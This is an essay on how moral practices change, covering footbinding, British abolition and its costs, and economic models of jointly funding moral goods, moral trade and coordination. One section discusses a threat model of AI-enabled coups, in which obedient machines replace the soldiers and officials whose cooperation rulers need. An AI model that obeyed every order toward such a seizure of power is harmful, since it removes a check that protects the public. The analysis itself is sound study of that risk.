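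Chinese writers condemned the pain of footbinding within a couple of centuries of its appearance, and the Manchu emperors occasionally tried to eradicate it. Appiah thinks national shame finally ended it. After decades of military defeats, reformers such as Kang Youwei told the throne that the custom made China a laughing-stock among foreigners. In a review of Appiah's book in The New York Review of Books, the historian David Brion Davis cites figures for a conservative rural area south of Beijing, where footbinding fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919.

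Marriage customs help explain why footbinding lasted and why it ended so fast. Tradition required parents to keep their sons from marrying women with unbound feet, so a couple who thought binding cruel would ruin their daughter's marriage prospects if they alone refused to do it. They might have cared a great deal and had no weakness of will, but they needed other families to change too, both in how they raised their daughters and in whom they let their sons marry. Once enough families had done so, parents could follow their consciences with little harm to their daughters' prospects.

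Appiah stresses the role of British working men's pride in the opposition to slavery. Slavery linked manual labour with a dishonoured class, and the workers resented this. He says that they were defending their own honour, not the dignity of the slaves. Honour can therefore motivate people to oppose a practice even if they care little about its victims, but it can also support a bad practice. It sustained duelling, and Chinese parents bound their daughters' feet partly to protect the family's honour. People who care about honour follow whatever code they have, so something else has to improve the code.

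Honour also differs from reputation when wrongdoing is easy to hide. Appiah mentions the fraudster Bernie Madoff, who won respect by giving charities money he didn't have. Deception can win a good name in this way, but it can't satisfy someone who wants to deserve respect.

Davis admires the book but doubts that honour was the single cause. Kang also argued that mothers with bound feet had weak children and that China had to compete with other nations, and these arguments seem to have been new. Old objections to duelling may have gained force as the class system changed. Davis's criticism is strongest on slavery, which almost everyone had accepted for millennia, including Aristotle and Aquinas. John Locke defended it in the New World, and Quakers were deeply involved in it until about 1760. Large numbers of Britons first encountered arguments against slavery in the late eighteenth century,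 at about the time the first antislavery societies appeared. This suggests that moral argument contributed much to the movement against slavery. Davis adds that we have no empirical way to establish the main actors' motives.

Appiah's examples show that good arguments against a practice can circulate for centuries without ending it. But a well-known argument may have persuaded few people, so the examples don't show that those who agreed with it continued the practice. To see what agreement can do, we need a case in which most people agreed that a practice was wrong.

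### From opinion to law in Britain

British abolition may be such a case. The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), write that by the mid-eighteenth century most Britons had long seen slavery as immoral, but that there was no significant support for doing anything about it before the early 1780s. This is hard to reconcile with Davis's account, unless most people's disapproval was mild and unreflective. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown describes people who were horrified by what they learned about the slave trade and then did nothing. He compares them to people today who know that eating meat is cruel and eat it anyway.

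Brown thinks the American Revolution created the conditions for a campaign against slavery. Americans blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters, which made a political issue of something people had kept quiet about. The Quakers, who had turned against slaveholding among their own members, did much of the organising, and Thomas Clarkson, then in his late twenties, supplied much of the energy. Brown says Clarkson hoped to make his name by it. *Making Change*, a chapter on honour in moral revolutions, argues that such movements succeed by creating an identity, in this case that of the "abolitionist", and people who have taken on that identity lose something if they don't take part.

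In 1788, abolitionist committees sent Parliament 102 petitions with probably more than 60,000 signatures. In 1791 and 1792, they sent 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to almost a fifth of the number of adult men in Britain. Signing took little effort, but it was one of the few ways people without a vote could press Parliament. The House of Commons passed a bill against the slave trade in 1792, and the House of Lords shelved it. War with revolutionary France then made every reform look dangerous. Parliament did not abolish the trade until 1807, and even then only about thirty members of the Commons were committed to abolition out of religious conviction.

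Slavery in the British colonies lasted another generation. By 1831, the abolitionists had 1,300 local societies. They pressed parliamentary candidates to promise to support abolition and published lists of those who did. In 1832, between 140 and 200 of these candidates won seats. In May 1833, abolitionists presented 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in Britain.

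Even then, Parliament paid the slave-owners £20 million, as part of a compromise that helped to secure freedom for more than 800,000 people, according to *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022). The Independent puts the sum at 40% of government expenditure in 1834, and Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts it at about 5% of GDP. Most abolitionists objected that nobody could legitimately own a person, but a Parliament dominated by the upper classes did not want to set a precedent against private property. The freed people received no compensation and had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until another campaign ended this in 1838. Marginal Revolution defends the payment as the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery. If so, broad moral agreement was not enough to overcome the people who profited from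 slavery, and the public also had to compensate them.

### What it cost to suppress the slave trade

Britain also spent sixty years trying to stop other countries from trading in slaves. Kaufmann and Pape call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died, mostly from disease, and that the effort cost Britain a share of its national income.

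| Source of loss | Average share of national income per year, 1808–67 |
|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic effort | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave-owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
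| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |

Kaufmann and Pape give the total as 1.78%, though the entries add up to 1.95%. The difference equals the entry for West African exports, so they may have left it out of the sum.

Most of this is business that Britain gave up rather than money it spent. The government bore the first three entries, which come to 0.22% of national income, almost the same as the 0.23% that rich countries gave in development aid with no commercial strings attached between 1975 and 1996. How much of the rest was a true loss depends on what else the merchants and sailors could do, since their ships could carry other things instead of slaves. But consumers did pay more for sugar. Even 0.22% a year is a lot to spend for sixty years on a cause that mainly benefits foreigners.

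At the peak, over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery patrol, according to Marginal Revolution, which draws on research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but they reduced the slave trade modestly at best. The largest fall came after Brazil, the biggest remaining buyer, acted against imports in 1850. British warships had entered its harbours that summer and burned slave ships.

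### Conviction or politics

Kaufmann and Pape argue that concern for Africans alone doesn't explain why the British public bore these costs. In their account, the core of the movement was Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England. Many believed that God would punish the whole nation for tolerating slavery. They also associated the planters with the aristocracy and the established Church, which denied Dissenters many rights at home. They cared about the slaves, but they also believed they were saving England, and material losses seemed small by comparison. *The Moral Geography of British Anti-Slavery Responsibilities* (2012) similarly finds that a sense of national complicity, more than compassion for people everywhere, led Britons to sign petitions and give up slave-grown produce.

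The three largest Dissenting groups made up only about 3.5% of English adults in 1807 and 6% by the mid-1830s. But after the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters were about 21% of the electorate. The two main parties were only 4 to 16 percentage points apart in the elections from 1835 to 1857, so no government could safely annoy Dissenters. Kaufmann and Pape call the result a "saintly logroll". Logrolling normally means trading votes on one issue for votes on another. But the abolitionists agreed on little besides slavery and would not compromise on it, so politicians who wanted their support or some of their moral prestige had to meet their demands.

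Other researchers think conviction mattered more. Gwee and Tan studied parliamentary votes on whether to end the costly patrols and found that ideology was the main factor behind support for them. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, argues that people who came to see the trade as an unconscionable violation of human rights deliberately destroyed it, even at great personal sacrifice. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa.

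*Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) tried to separate values from interests using about 12,000 petitions and the votes of members of parliament on slavery in 1833. Industrialising areas petitioned more, and members with industrial interests were more likely to vote against slavery. These members had little to lose from abolition, since only one manufacturer in Parliament had links to a plantation. But interest alone doesn't explain the votes. About 30% of members with merchant interests had links to slave ownership, compared with 7% of those with noble titles. Yet the merchants were fairly neutral, while the nobles leaned against abolition, though not by a statistically significant margin. In their speeches, nobles used less of the language of fairness and harm than other members, and industrialists used more. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that both values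 and economic interest mattered.

Enslaved people also made slavery harder to maintain by revolting. In *‘Slavery had gone unchallenged for two centuries’*, Gelien Matthews argues that revolts in Barbados, Demerara and Jamaica helped to persuade Parliament that the alternative to emancipation was continued war. Radburn adds in the same piece that trade with India was by then becoming more important than Caribbean slavery, and that suppressing other countries' slave trade gave Britain a pretext to police the seas and annex territory in Africa.

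Brown thinks it is a mistake to look for selfless people. With one possible exception, the Quaker Anthony Benezet, every abolitionist he can think of had another purpose that mattered at least as much to them as abolition. He does not think this makes them insincere.

The history of Britain's sugar duties suggests how much the wider public would pay to oppose slavery. From 1835 to 1846, duties that favoured sugar from the British colonies, where slavery was ending, cost consumers at least £5 million a year. Abolitionists and free-traders then came into conflict, and Parliament equalised the duties on colonial and foreign sugar. Brazil and Cuba bought more slaves to grow more sugar. Kaufmann and Pape say that this was the only time mass mobilisation defeated the abolitionists after 1835. The public had tolerated the expense for eleven years, but many people preferred cheap sugar once a popular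 movement offered it.

The British case shows moral motivation mainly in a minority who cared intensely and happened to hold the balance of power. Most other people seem to have agreed with them, signed when asked and put up with costs they barely noticed. This is encouraging if most people's moral motives are weak, because a determined minority can sometimes bind everyone else. But their success depended on closely matched parties and on rulers who had something to fear from the public.

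### When practice changes belief

Sometimes the law changes first and people change their minds afterwards. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of the Mormon Church, which had treated polygamy as a very important religious practice. The United States government put the Church under intense pressure, and in 1887 Congress dissolved it as a corporation and moved to seize its property. Three years later, the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation that polygamy should end. Most Mormons now disapprove of it.

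The change was less sudden than the revelation suggests. Some leaders continued to approve plural marriages in secret, and in 1904 the Church threatened to expel anyone who entered one. Some believers in polygamy eventually formed their own groups, so Mormon opinion changed partly because these believers were no longer in the Church. But many members' children grew up seeing polygamy as something other people did, and had no reason to defend it.

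The world's present agreement that slavery is wrong may have a similar origin. Brown says that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or force, and he doubts that economic development alone would have ended it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention Germany and Japan, which embraced democratic values after losing the Second World War.

People who have to obey a rule may find it uncomfortable to keep believing it is wrong, and those who criticize it publicly may lose friends or business. A society can act before its members agree on what is right, because one group can impose a practice and agreement can follow. But enforcement can also spread false beliefs, as the history of religious conversion by conquest shows.

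### If rulers no longer need people's cooperation

British ministers listened to abolitionists because they needed votes and feared unrest, and planters feared revolts because they depended on the labour of the people they enslaved. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or obey so slowly that nothing happens. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this check. If machines loyal to one person could do the work of soldiers and civil servants, that person would need few other people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

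A strike does not threaten an employer whose workers are machines, and a ruler can more easily ignore a petition with a million signatures if the signers can't vote the ruler out or stop the country from working. Much would depend on how people designed the machines. An AI official that refused unlawful orders would preserve some of the check that human officials place on rulers, but one that obeyed every order would constrain a ruler less than a human clerk does.

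A ruler in this position might still care about honour, but if he wanted only to receive respect, he could surround himself with people and machines that praised him. Honour would restrain him only if he wanted to deserve respect and his code forbade what he was tempted to do.

### A single ruler with good advice

Some early readers of the Forethought essay thought that even a world dictator with good advice would have a good chance of bringing about an excellent future. This view has some merit, because a ruler who wanted to do right could do it fast. The House of Commons voted to end the slave trade in 1792, but British ships went on carrying tens of thousands of captives across the Atlantic in most years until 1807. A convinced autocrat with obedient officials could have stopped them at once, without having to compensate anyone.

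But a ruler with other aims can act just as quickly. The French revolutionaries abolished slavery in the 1790s, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. When one person rules, the outcome depends on that person's motives. Suppose that 6% of people would make real sacrifices to do what is right, which is roughly the share of English adults who belonged to Dissenting groups in the 1830s. In a closely divided electorate, such a minority may get much of what it wants. But if one person chosen at random held all the power, there would be a 94% chance that this person came from outside the minority.

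Good advice would not change these odds much. A ruler can forbid his advisers to question his aims, or listen to them and then do as he likes, and he has less reason than anyone to fear the consequences. He might also have done terrible things to gain power, which would give him a strong reason not to want an honest account of them.

Psychologists have tested in small ways whether having power changes a person's motives. In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) had students write about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day, then let each take up to ten points from a shared pool. Students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whether or not being moral was central to how they saw themselves. Among students who wrote about power, those for whom being moral was central took about 5.5, and those for whom it mattered less took about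 7.5. This suggests that power magnifies the moral commitment a person already has.

*Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants controlled what other people were actually paid. Those with more followers and more options were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. People who scored higher on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

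Findings like this have not always replicated. In 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that recalling an experience of having power made people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. *Many Labs 3*, which repeated ten psychology experiments with about 3,000 participants, mostly students at some twenty universities, did not find the effect. The study by DeCelles and colleagues used a similar writing exercise and a much smaller sample, so its result needs a large replication before anyone relies on it. The experiments also involved small sums and no lasting power, so they provide little evidence about someone who rules the world for decades.

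Such a ruler would not be a random person either. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang found in 2017 that Indian students who appeared to cheat in a dice game were more likely to want government jobs. In Denmark, where the public service has a reputation for honesty, Sebastian Barfoort and colleagues found in 2019 that students who appeared to cheat were less likely to want such jobs. This is plausibly because jobs that offer chances to abuse power attract people who would take them. Unchecked rule offers more such chances than any job, and someone who gained it through a coup would also have been willing to break the law and probably to risk other people's lives.

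People who want to do good also seek influence, and they are often vain. Discussing reformers like Clarkson, Brown says he doesn't see how anyone can be a major actor in the world without being on "an ego trip". But Clarkson still had to persuade Parliament, which a ruler with an army of obedient machines would not need to do.

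## Paying jointly for what everyone values a little

Someone who would never give away a tenth of her own income may still vote for a tax that takes a tenth of everybody's. Suppose she values a pound in a poor household a thousandth as much as a pound of her own. If she alone gives a pound, the gift is worth a tenth of a penny to her. If a million people like her each give a pound, she still loses only one pound, but the poor receive a million, which is worth £1,000 to her. She can therefore favour the tax without caring any more about the poor than she did before.

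In *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (Forethought, 2026), Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that bargains of this kind could largely determine how well the future goes. A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it, such as an end to extreme poverty or factory farming. Their argument is the most hopeful answer to the worry about weak motives, because it implies that people who care only slightly about doing right might agree to spend nearly everything on it.

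### An older argument for taxing the rich

Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, attacks minimum wages, farm price supports and compulsory pensions, but defends government help for the poor. He writes that poverty distresses him and that he benefits equally from its relief whether he or someone else pays. People might therefore all be willing to give "provided everyone else did", but give less without that assurance. He thought public pressure could provide the assurance in a small community, but much less easily in a large, impersonal one.

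Hochman and Rodgers's *Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (1969) developed the idea into an economic theory in which redistribution can leave even the people who pay for it better off by their own standards. According to *The Hardest of All the Problems*, a history of the theory, their colleague James Buchanan at first made a broader case for redistribution but had largely abandoned that approach by the mid-1970s.

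In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) imagines a kingdom of a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant and cares about himself as much as about all the peasants together. Welfare is logarithmic in income, so a dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble. But a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself. If he gives away a dollar, the peasant's benefit is therefore worth only a hundredth as much to him as what he loses, so he keeps it. But if a tax takes a dollar from every noble, the peasants get $1,000, and their benefit is worth ten times as much to him as his loss. On these figures, the nobles would prefer any income tax of up to about 90%, with the revenue shared equally, to no tax, and they would like a rate of about 45% best.

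### Ten billion people with $100 trillion

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor apply the same reasoning to a much richer world. In their example, ten billion people share $100 trillion equally, so each has $10,000. Each person's utility is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*.

Here she spends *x* on basics, such as food, shelter and personal luxuries. She spends *y* on an idiosyncratic good, something only she values, such as simulated copies of herself. Everyone together spends *g* on a moral good they all value, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people.

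When people act separately, each compares what one more dollar would add in each use.

1. A dollar spent on the idiosyncratic good adds 0.025, however much of it she already has.
2. A dollar spent on the shared good adds 5 × 10⁻¹², which is five billion times less, so she never buys any.
3. A dollar spent on basics adds 1/(2√*x*). This falls to 0.025 when √*x* is 20, so she stops at $400.

She therefore spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on the idiosyncratic good. All ten billion people together spend $4 trillion on basics, $96 trillion on idiosyncratic goods and nothing on the shared good.

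Now suppose they can act together, so that whenever she puts a dollar into the shared good, everyone else does too. The shared good then receives $10 billion for each dollar she puts in, which is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to her. This is twice what she gets from a dollar of the idiosyncratic good, so she stops buying that. An extra dollar of basics is worth more than 0.05 only until √*x* reaches 10, so she now spends only $100 on them. Her other $9,900 goes to the shared good, which receives $99 trillion in total. Her utility rises from 260 to 505, even though she no longer buys any copies of herself and spends three-quarters less on basics.

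The result depends on how many people take part. With *n* people, a dollar from each is worth *n* × 5 × 10⁻¹² to any one of them, which exceeds 0.025 only if *n* is greater than five billion. Four billion people with $10,000 each would spend nothing on the shared good, while six billion would spend about 97% of their money on it. The change is abrupt because both preferences are linear.

Forethought infers that what people's shared aims are might matter more than how much people care about them, as long as everyone cares at least a bit. But if the ten billion people in the example valued the shared good slightly less than half as much, they would go back to buying copies of themselves. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that people will value idiosyncratic goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will be a few billion. These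 figures are guesses, and the number of people who would have to cooperate depends on the ratio.

A commenter on *Moral public goods* objected that Christiano's nobles are just charitable enough to support redistribution but not charitable enough to give, which might seldom be true of real people. Christiano replied that in a country the size of the United States, giving individually takes more than a million times as much concern for others as supporting redistribution does. In the ten-billion-person example, it takes ten billion times as much. People can therefore vary enormously in how much they care and still all gain from paying jointly.

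The assumption of equal wealth is a more serious limitation. Suppose instead that wealth varies and everyone contributes 1 per cent of theirs. This raises $1 trillion, and spending it on the shared good is worth 5 units of utility to each person, rich or poor. Someone with $10,000 pays $100, which would have bought her 2.5 units of the idiosyncratic good, so she gains. Someone with $1 million pays $10,000, which would have bought 250 units, so she loses. Anyone with more than $20,000, twice the average, would rather not join. A rich person might agree to pay the same sum as everyone else, but the fund would then receive little of a large fortune. If AI makes a few people vastly richer than the rest, those with most of the money may have the least to gain from a joint fund.

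### One ruler or many people

A ruler who owned the entire $100 trillion and had the same preferences would spend $400 on basics, the rest on copies of himself and nothing on the shared good. Nobody else would have money to match his contribution, so each dollar he gave would add only a dollar to the shared good, and he would value that five billion times less than a dollar's worth of copies.

When returns diminish, a ruler spends a larger share on a shared good than many people acting separately. Suppose that each of 100 people has the utility √*x* + √*g*/10, where *x* is her spending on herself and *g* is everyone's spending on the shared good. If one of them owned everything, she would spend about 1% on the shared good. If they owned equal parts and acted separately, they would spend about 0.01%, because each would have less money and so more pressing uses for it. If they acted together,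 they would spend half. Forethought derives the same ranking for a family of similar functions.

But acting together does not always beat having a single ruler. Suppose 100 people have 200 units of wealth between them. Each wants one unit for herself, has no use for a second, and values a unit of the shared good at 0.005. A ruler who held all the wealth would keep one unit and give away 199. The hundred people would keep one unit each and give away 100. Even acting together, they would not give more, because another unit from everyone would be worth only 0.5 to each of them, less than the unit she would give up.

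| Preferences | Share given by one ruler | By many people acting separately | By many people acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in both goods (10 billion people) | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Diminishing returns in both (100 people) | 1% | 0.01% | 50% |
| Personal wants that stop at one unit (100 people) | 99.5% | 50% | 50% |
| A fixed 5% for giving | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The comparison assumes that the ruler wants what everyone else wants, which is unlikely for someone who has seized power. Still, it shows why Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor recommend spreading power widely only if people can also coordinate. If they can't, dividing the wealth among them may leave the shared good with less funding than a ruler would have given it.

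### People who give a fixed share

Coordination doesn't change how much someone gives if she always gives a fixed share of her wealth. The earlier formula for such a person was 0.95 ln(*c*) + 0.05 ln(*g*), where *c* is her own spending and *g* is her gift. If ten billion people match the gift, the last term becomes 0.05 ln(10¹⁰ × *g*), which equals 0.05 ln(*g*) plus a constant. The constant raises her utility but doesn't change which split is best for her, so she still gives 5%. Forethought thinks this fits how people behave today, since they very rarely move much more of their spending to charity when they learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than others.

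However, Forethought also notes that *g* in such a formula is the person's own gift, not the total, so the shared good is no longer really a public good for her. If she cared about the total instead, coordination would matter again. In that case, a hundred people with the same formula would give about 0.05% each if they acted separately, because each would also benefit from the others' gifts, but 5% if they acted together. How much coordination matters therefore depends largely on whether people want the good to exist or want to have contributed to it. Many experiments with small gifts can't distinguish these motives.

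Christiano himself doubts that most people's altruism is linear. If they valued themselves more than ten million times as much as a stranger, almost no donation would make sense to them, yet people do donate. If they valued themselves less than that, they would care about themselves less than 1% as much as about the rest of the world combined, and would gladly give up their whole future to make everyone else's life a little better. Christiano suggests that people instead give as they would to a local park, by contributing to a shared project. People who give in this way might well agree to pay a fair share of something large, but it is less clear that they would agree to give up 99% of their wealth.

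### Why people might not pay

Even when everyone would gain from a joint fund, each person has an incentive to let others pay for it. In the ten-billion-person example, the choice looks like this.

| What one person does | Her utility if everyone else pays | Her utility if nobody else pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $9,900 into the fund | 505 | 10 |
| Spends it on herself | 755 | 260 |

She is better off keeping her money whatever the others do. Her share is a ten-billionth of the fund, so withholding it reduces her benefit from the shared good by about 0.00000005 units. But if everyone reasons this way, each ends up with 260 units instead of 505. Sellers can often prevent free-riding by excluding people who don't pay. Harbour fees, for example, may once have paid for lighthouses. But nobody can exclude people who don't pay from the satisfaction of knowing that poverty has ended.

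In an assurance contract, each person promises to pay if enough others sign. The simplest version takes effect only if everyone who values the good signs. This prevents free-riding, but the good gets no funding if even one person refuses, perhaps because they are irrational or because the organisers misjudged what they wanted.

A contract that needs only 90% of people to sign is less fragile, but it brings back the temptation to free-ride. Forethought models 1,000 people who value a dollar of the shared good at 1% of a dollar spent on themselves. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays $1, and the resulting $900 is worth $9 to each of the 1,000 people. If exactly 899 others sign, a person's signature is decisive and gains her $8. If more than 899 others sign, she pays a dollar even though the contract would have succeeded without her. In the equilibrium Forethought calculates, each person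 signs with a probability of about 89.5%. Her chance of being decisive is then about 4%, just enough to balance the risk of paying unnecessarily, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time. In another equilibrium, nobody signs.

The contract succeeds more often when the gains are enormous. With 100 million people who value spending on the shared good 0.1% as much as spending on themselves, it succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it 0.001% as much, it succeeds 0.001% of the time, even though success would still give everyone $900 worth of benefit for a dollar.

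Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor were at first optimistic that superintelligent AI would make voluntary deals work, by making them easier to negotiate and promises more credible. They became more sceptical after looking at the alternatives. A dominant assurance contract pays signers a little if the contract fails, but people free-ride because they hope it will succeed without them. Quadratic funding matches people's donations, but someone has to supply the matching money. They also cite a proof by Saijo and Yamato (2010) that some kinds of one-round schemes cannot guarantee that everyone will contribute. Schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who has paid so far, might do better, but Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor have spent less time on those.

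Advanced technology could also create a new way to free-ride. Suppose the engineer expects someone to organise a contract among all who care about digital minds, and she can alter her own motives. If she makes herself stop caring, the organisers will see that no deal would interest her and leave her out. The others will still pay, so the digital minds she cares about today will be well treated, and she will keep her money. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody will be left who cares. If the organisers can check people's past values, they could commit in advance to a contract that requires everyone who ever cared to join. Then the engineer would make the deal fail if she stopped caring, which is bad by her present standards. But she might commit before the organisers do, and it is unclear who would manage to commit first.

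A social norm could replace the contract. *Distributed public goods provision* (Christiano, 2020) proposes that people give 100 times what they would gain if a public good received 1% more funding. In the ten-billion-person example, 1% of the $99 trillion fund is $990 billion, which is worth 4.95 units to each person. For someone who values a dollar at 0.05 units, that equals $99, so under the norm she gives $9,900, the same amount she pays when everyone acts together. But the norm doesn't give a self-interested person any reason to follow it. Forethought doubts that social pressure works well in communities larger than hundreds or thousands of people, and this example has ten billion.

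### Letting a government collect the money

A tax solves the free-rider problem by making everyone pay. In the ten-billion-person example, everyone would vote for a government that made them all pay $9,900, because each prefers 505 units to 260. Forethought currently thinks the best approach is to spread power widely and let governments tax people for the shared goods they vote for. It therefore argues against a future where individuals fully control their own resources, and against one with millions of independent states and no way to make them contribute. It admits that governments also make people pay for things they don't value, and that a minority's moral aims may get nothing. A government can also collect the tax only while it has power over the rich.

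If people already give voluntarily, a tax may add less than it raises. Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, shows that donors who care about the recipients' welfare will cut their gifts by a dollar for every dollar the government takes from them and transfers. The poor gain nothing until private giving has fallen to zero, unless the government makes each further gift more attractive, for example by subsidising it. Donors who enjoy the act of giving would probably cut back by less. Warr's result does not affect the ten-billion-person example, where nobody gives anything on their own.

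Governments can also free-ride on each other. Christiano imagines that people in rich countries care equally about themselves, their country and the world. Each country acting alone might then send abroad 10% of the money it redistributes, although everyone would prefer an agreement that each send 50%.

One reader of *Moral public goods* asked why countries work together on pollution, disease and weapons but seem to make so little effort to coordinate foreign aid. The reader suspected that donors mainly want to feel or look like good people. Christiano replied that rich countries have a long-standing target of giving 0.7% of national income, and thought that countries fall short of their climate promises just as badly. The reader answered that the theory predicts that large countries will be more generous, because their aid makes more difference to world poverty, but small ones such as Norway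 and Luxembourg give the largest shares of their income. Christiano did not think this was very important, but agreed that Americans don't want to spend much on aid. That is a problem for the hopeful argument, because the American government can already tax hundreds of millions of people, and its voters could choose to give far more.

### Cooperating without any contact

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor also discuss a stranger possibility, evidential cooperation in large worlds, which needs no contract or government. If the universe is big enough, it contains a vast number of beings who make decisions much as you do but are too far away to communicate with you. If you spend a dollar on something all of you value, you get evidence that they are doing the same, whereas if you spend it on copies of yourself, you get evidence that they are buying copies of themselves, which are worth nothing to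 you.

Your dollar is therefore multiplied by roughly the number of these beings who share your moral aims divided by the number who share your idiosyncratic ones. With the preferences in the ten-billion-person example, this multiplier has to exceed five billion. If the distant beings' decisions were only 1% correlated with yours, and none shared your idiosyncratic aims, about 500 billion of them would be enough.

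You would no longer gain by free-riding, because if you kept your money, you would learn that the others were probably keeping theirs. The distribution of power on Earth would not matter either. Even a world dictator who wanted copies of himself might find the shared good a better use of his money.

This argument depends on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Evidential decision theorists recommend the act that would be the best news, including news about things the act does not cause. Causal decision theorists count only what the act causes. They would say that a person who prefers copies should buy copies, because her choice does not affect what the distant beings do. Someone who accepts the evidential view might still doubt that the beings exist or that their choices resemble hers. The three writers disagree about the size of the multiplier because they disagree about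 how often beings who decide as she does would also share her idiosyncratic aims.

MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the idea makes him more optimistic. But he would not rely much on a prediction about future people's decision theories and cosmology that "me and my friends thought at the pub a couple of months ago".

### What the money would buy

Pooling money makes a shared aim cheaper for each contributor, whether or not the aim is good. Forethought gives the examples of people who join together to punish wrongdoers excessively or to leave huge regions of space as nature reserves, and would prefer that they spent the money on themselves. Humans might also favour minds like their own and pay for happy human societies, even if other kinds of minds could flourish more with the same resources.

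Another danger is that people agree most easily on what is useful. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe in their Forethought essay that health, wealth and autonomy help people achieve many different goals, so today's agreement about them may not extend to what is good in itself. MacAskill has a similar concern about cooperation with distant beings. Every civilisation needs knowledge and must survive, he told 80,000 Hours, and people tend to start valuing such things for their own sake. If only happiness has value in itself, a fund that all civilisations supported might pay for something else.

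Moral convergence would remove some of these dangers, because people who all held the same correct moral beliefs would no longer fund a mistaken aim thinking it was right. But they also need to want the same thing, at least a little. If everyone stuck to a favourite cause, as the first Alice does, they might have nothing to pool their money for. Even a faint wish to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, would give people who agreed about morality a common aim.

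That aim would still have to compete with narrower loyalties. Forethought considers a nationalist who values a unit of spending on herself at 1, on her nation at 0.01 and on the universal good, which everyone shares, at 0.0001. If a billion fellow nationalists each spend a unit on the nation, this is worth 10 million to her. If all ten billion people each spend a unit on the universal good, it is worth only 1 million. She would choose the universal good only if she valued a unit spent on it more than a tenth as much as a unit spent on her nation. If the world consisted of ten such nations, each would fund its own project, and nobody would fund the good that all ten billion people believed to be best.

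## What a motivated minority can obtain by trade

A joint fund needs many people who each care a little, but trade can help even when almost nobody cares, as long as those few own something the others want. They can buy resources from people who have no moral use for them, or pay those people to behave better.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use "partial AM-convergence" (AM stands for "accurate and motivational") to mean that some people come to hold the correct moral view and want to spend most of what they control on doing whatever is best, while everyone else has other aims. The motivated group could be as small as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today. In a summary for Forethought, MacAskill calls trade between such groups the most likely way to get close to the best possible future.

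### Paying people who don't care

Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to the poor and thinks animals don't matter morally. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. In another, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Since their gifts would cancel out, they give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead.

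If everyone agreed about morality, Rebecca and Christopher would support the same side and have nothing to trade. But Victoria could still pay a man to give up meat, which Ord also counts as moral trade. Ord thinks the theory works the same whether people's moral views are more like beliefs or desires. So the man could share all of Victoria's moral beliefs and still trade with her, because she wants to act on them more than he does.

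Suppose eating meat is worth £300 a year to him. If he doesn't care about animals at all, he will want at least £300 to stop. If doing the right thing is worth £50 to him, he will stop for a little over £250. His motive is too weak to change his behaviour by itself, but it reduces what Victoria has to pay him to stop.

Shared beliefs can also make such deals riskier for the buyer. Victoria needs to know that the man has stopped eating meat, and that he would not have stopped without her money. Ord calls confidence on the second point "counterfactual trust". The man could put down a deposit that he loses if he cheats, but no contract can establish what he would have done without the money. If he already believes that eating meat is wrong, he may have been about to stop anyway.

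Payments can also tempt people to start behaving badly so that someone will pay them to stop. Ord doubts that this could make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers they believed did harm. But if many buyers act separately, each may get a good deal while their offers together encourage more people to eat meat.

Some people will object to paying people to do what they already ought to do, as abolitionists objected to compensating slave-owners. Ord replies that societies already give people non-moral reasons to behave well, such as the threat of prison. He also cites Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, even if at first they do them for the wrong reasons. Trade might therefore strengthen the weak moral motives that made it necessary, though this argument rests on Aristotle's view and not on evidence about people who were paid.

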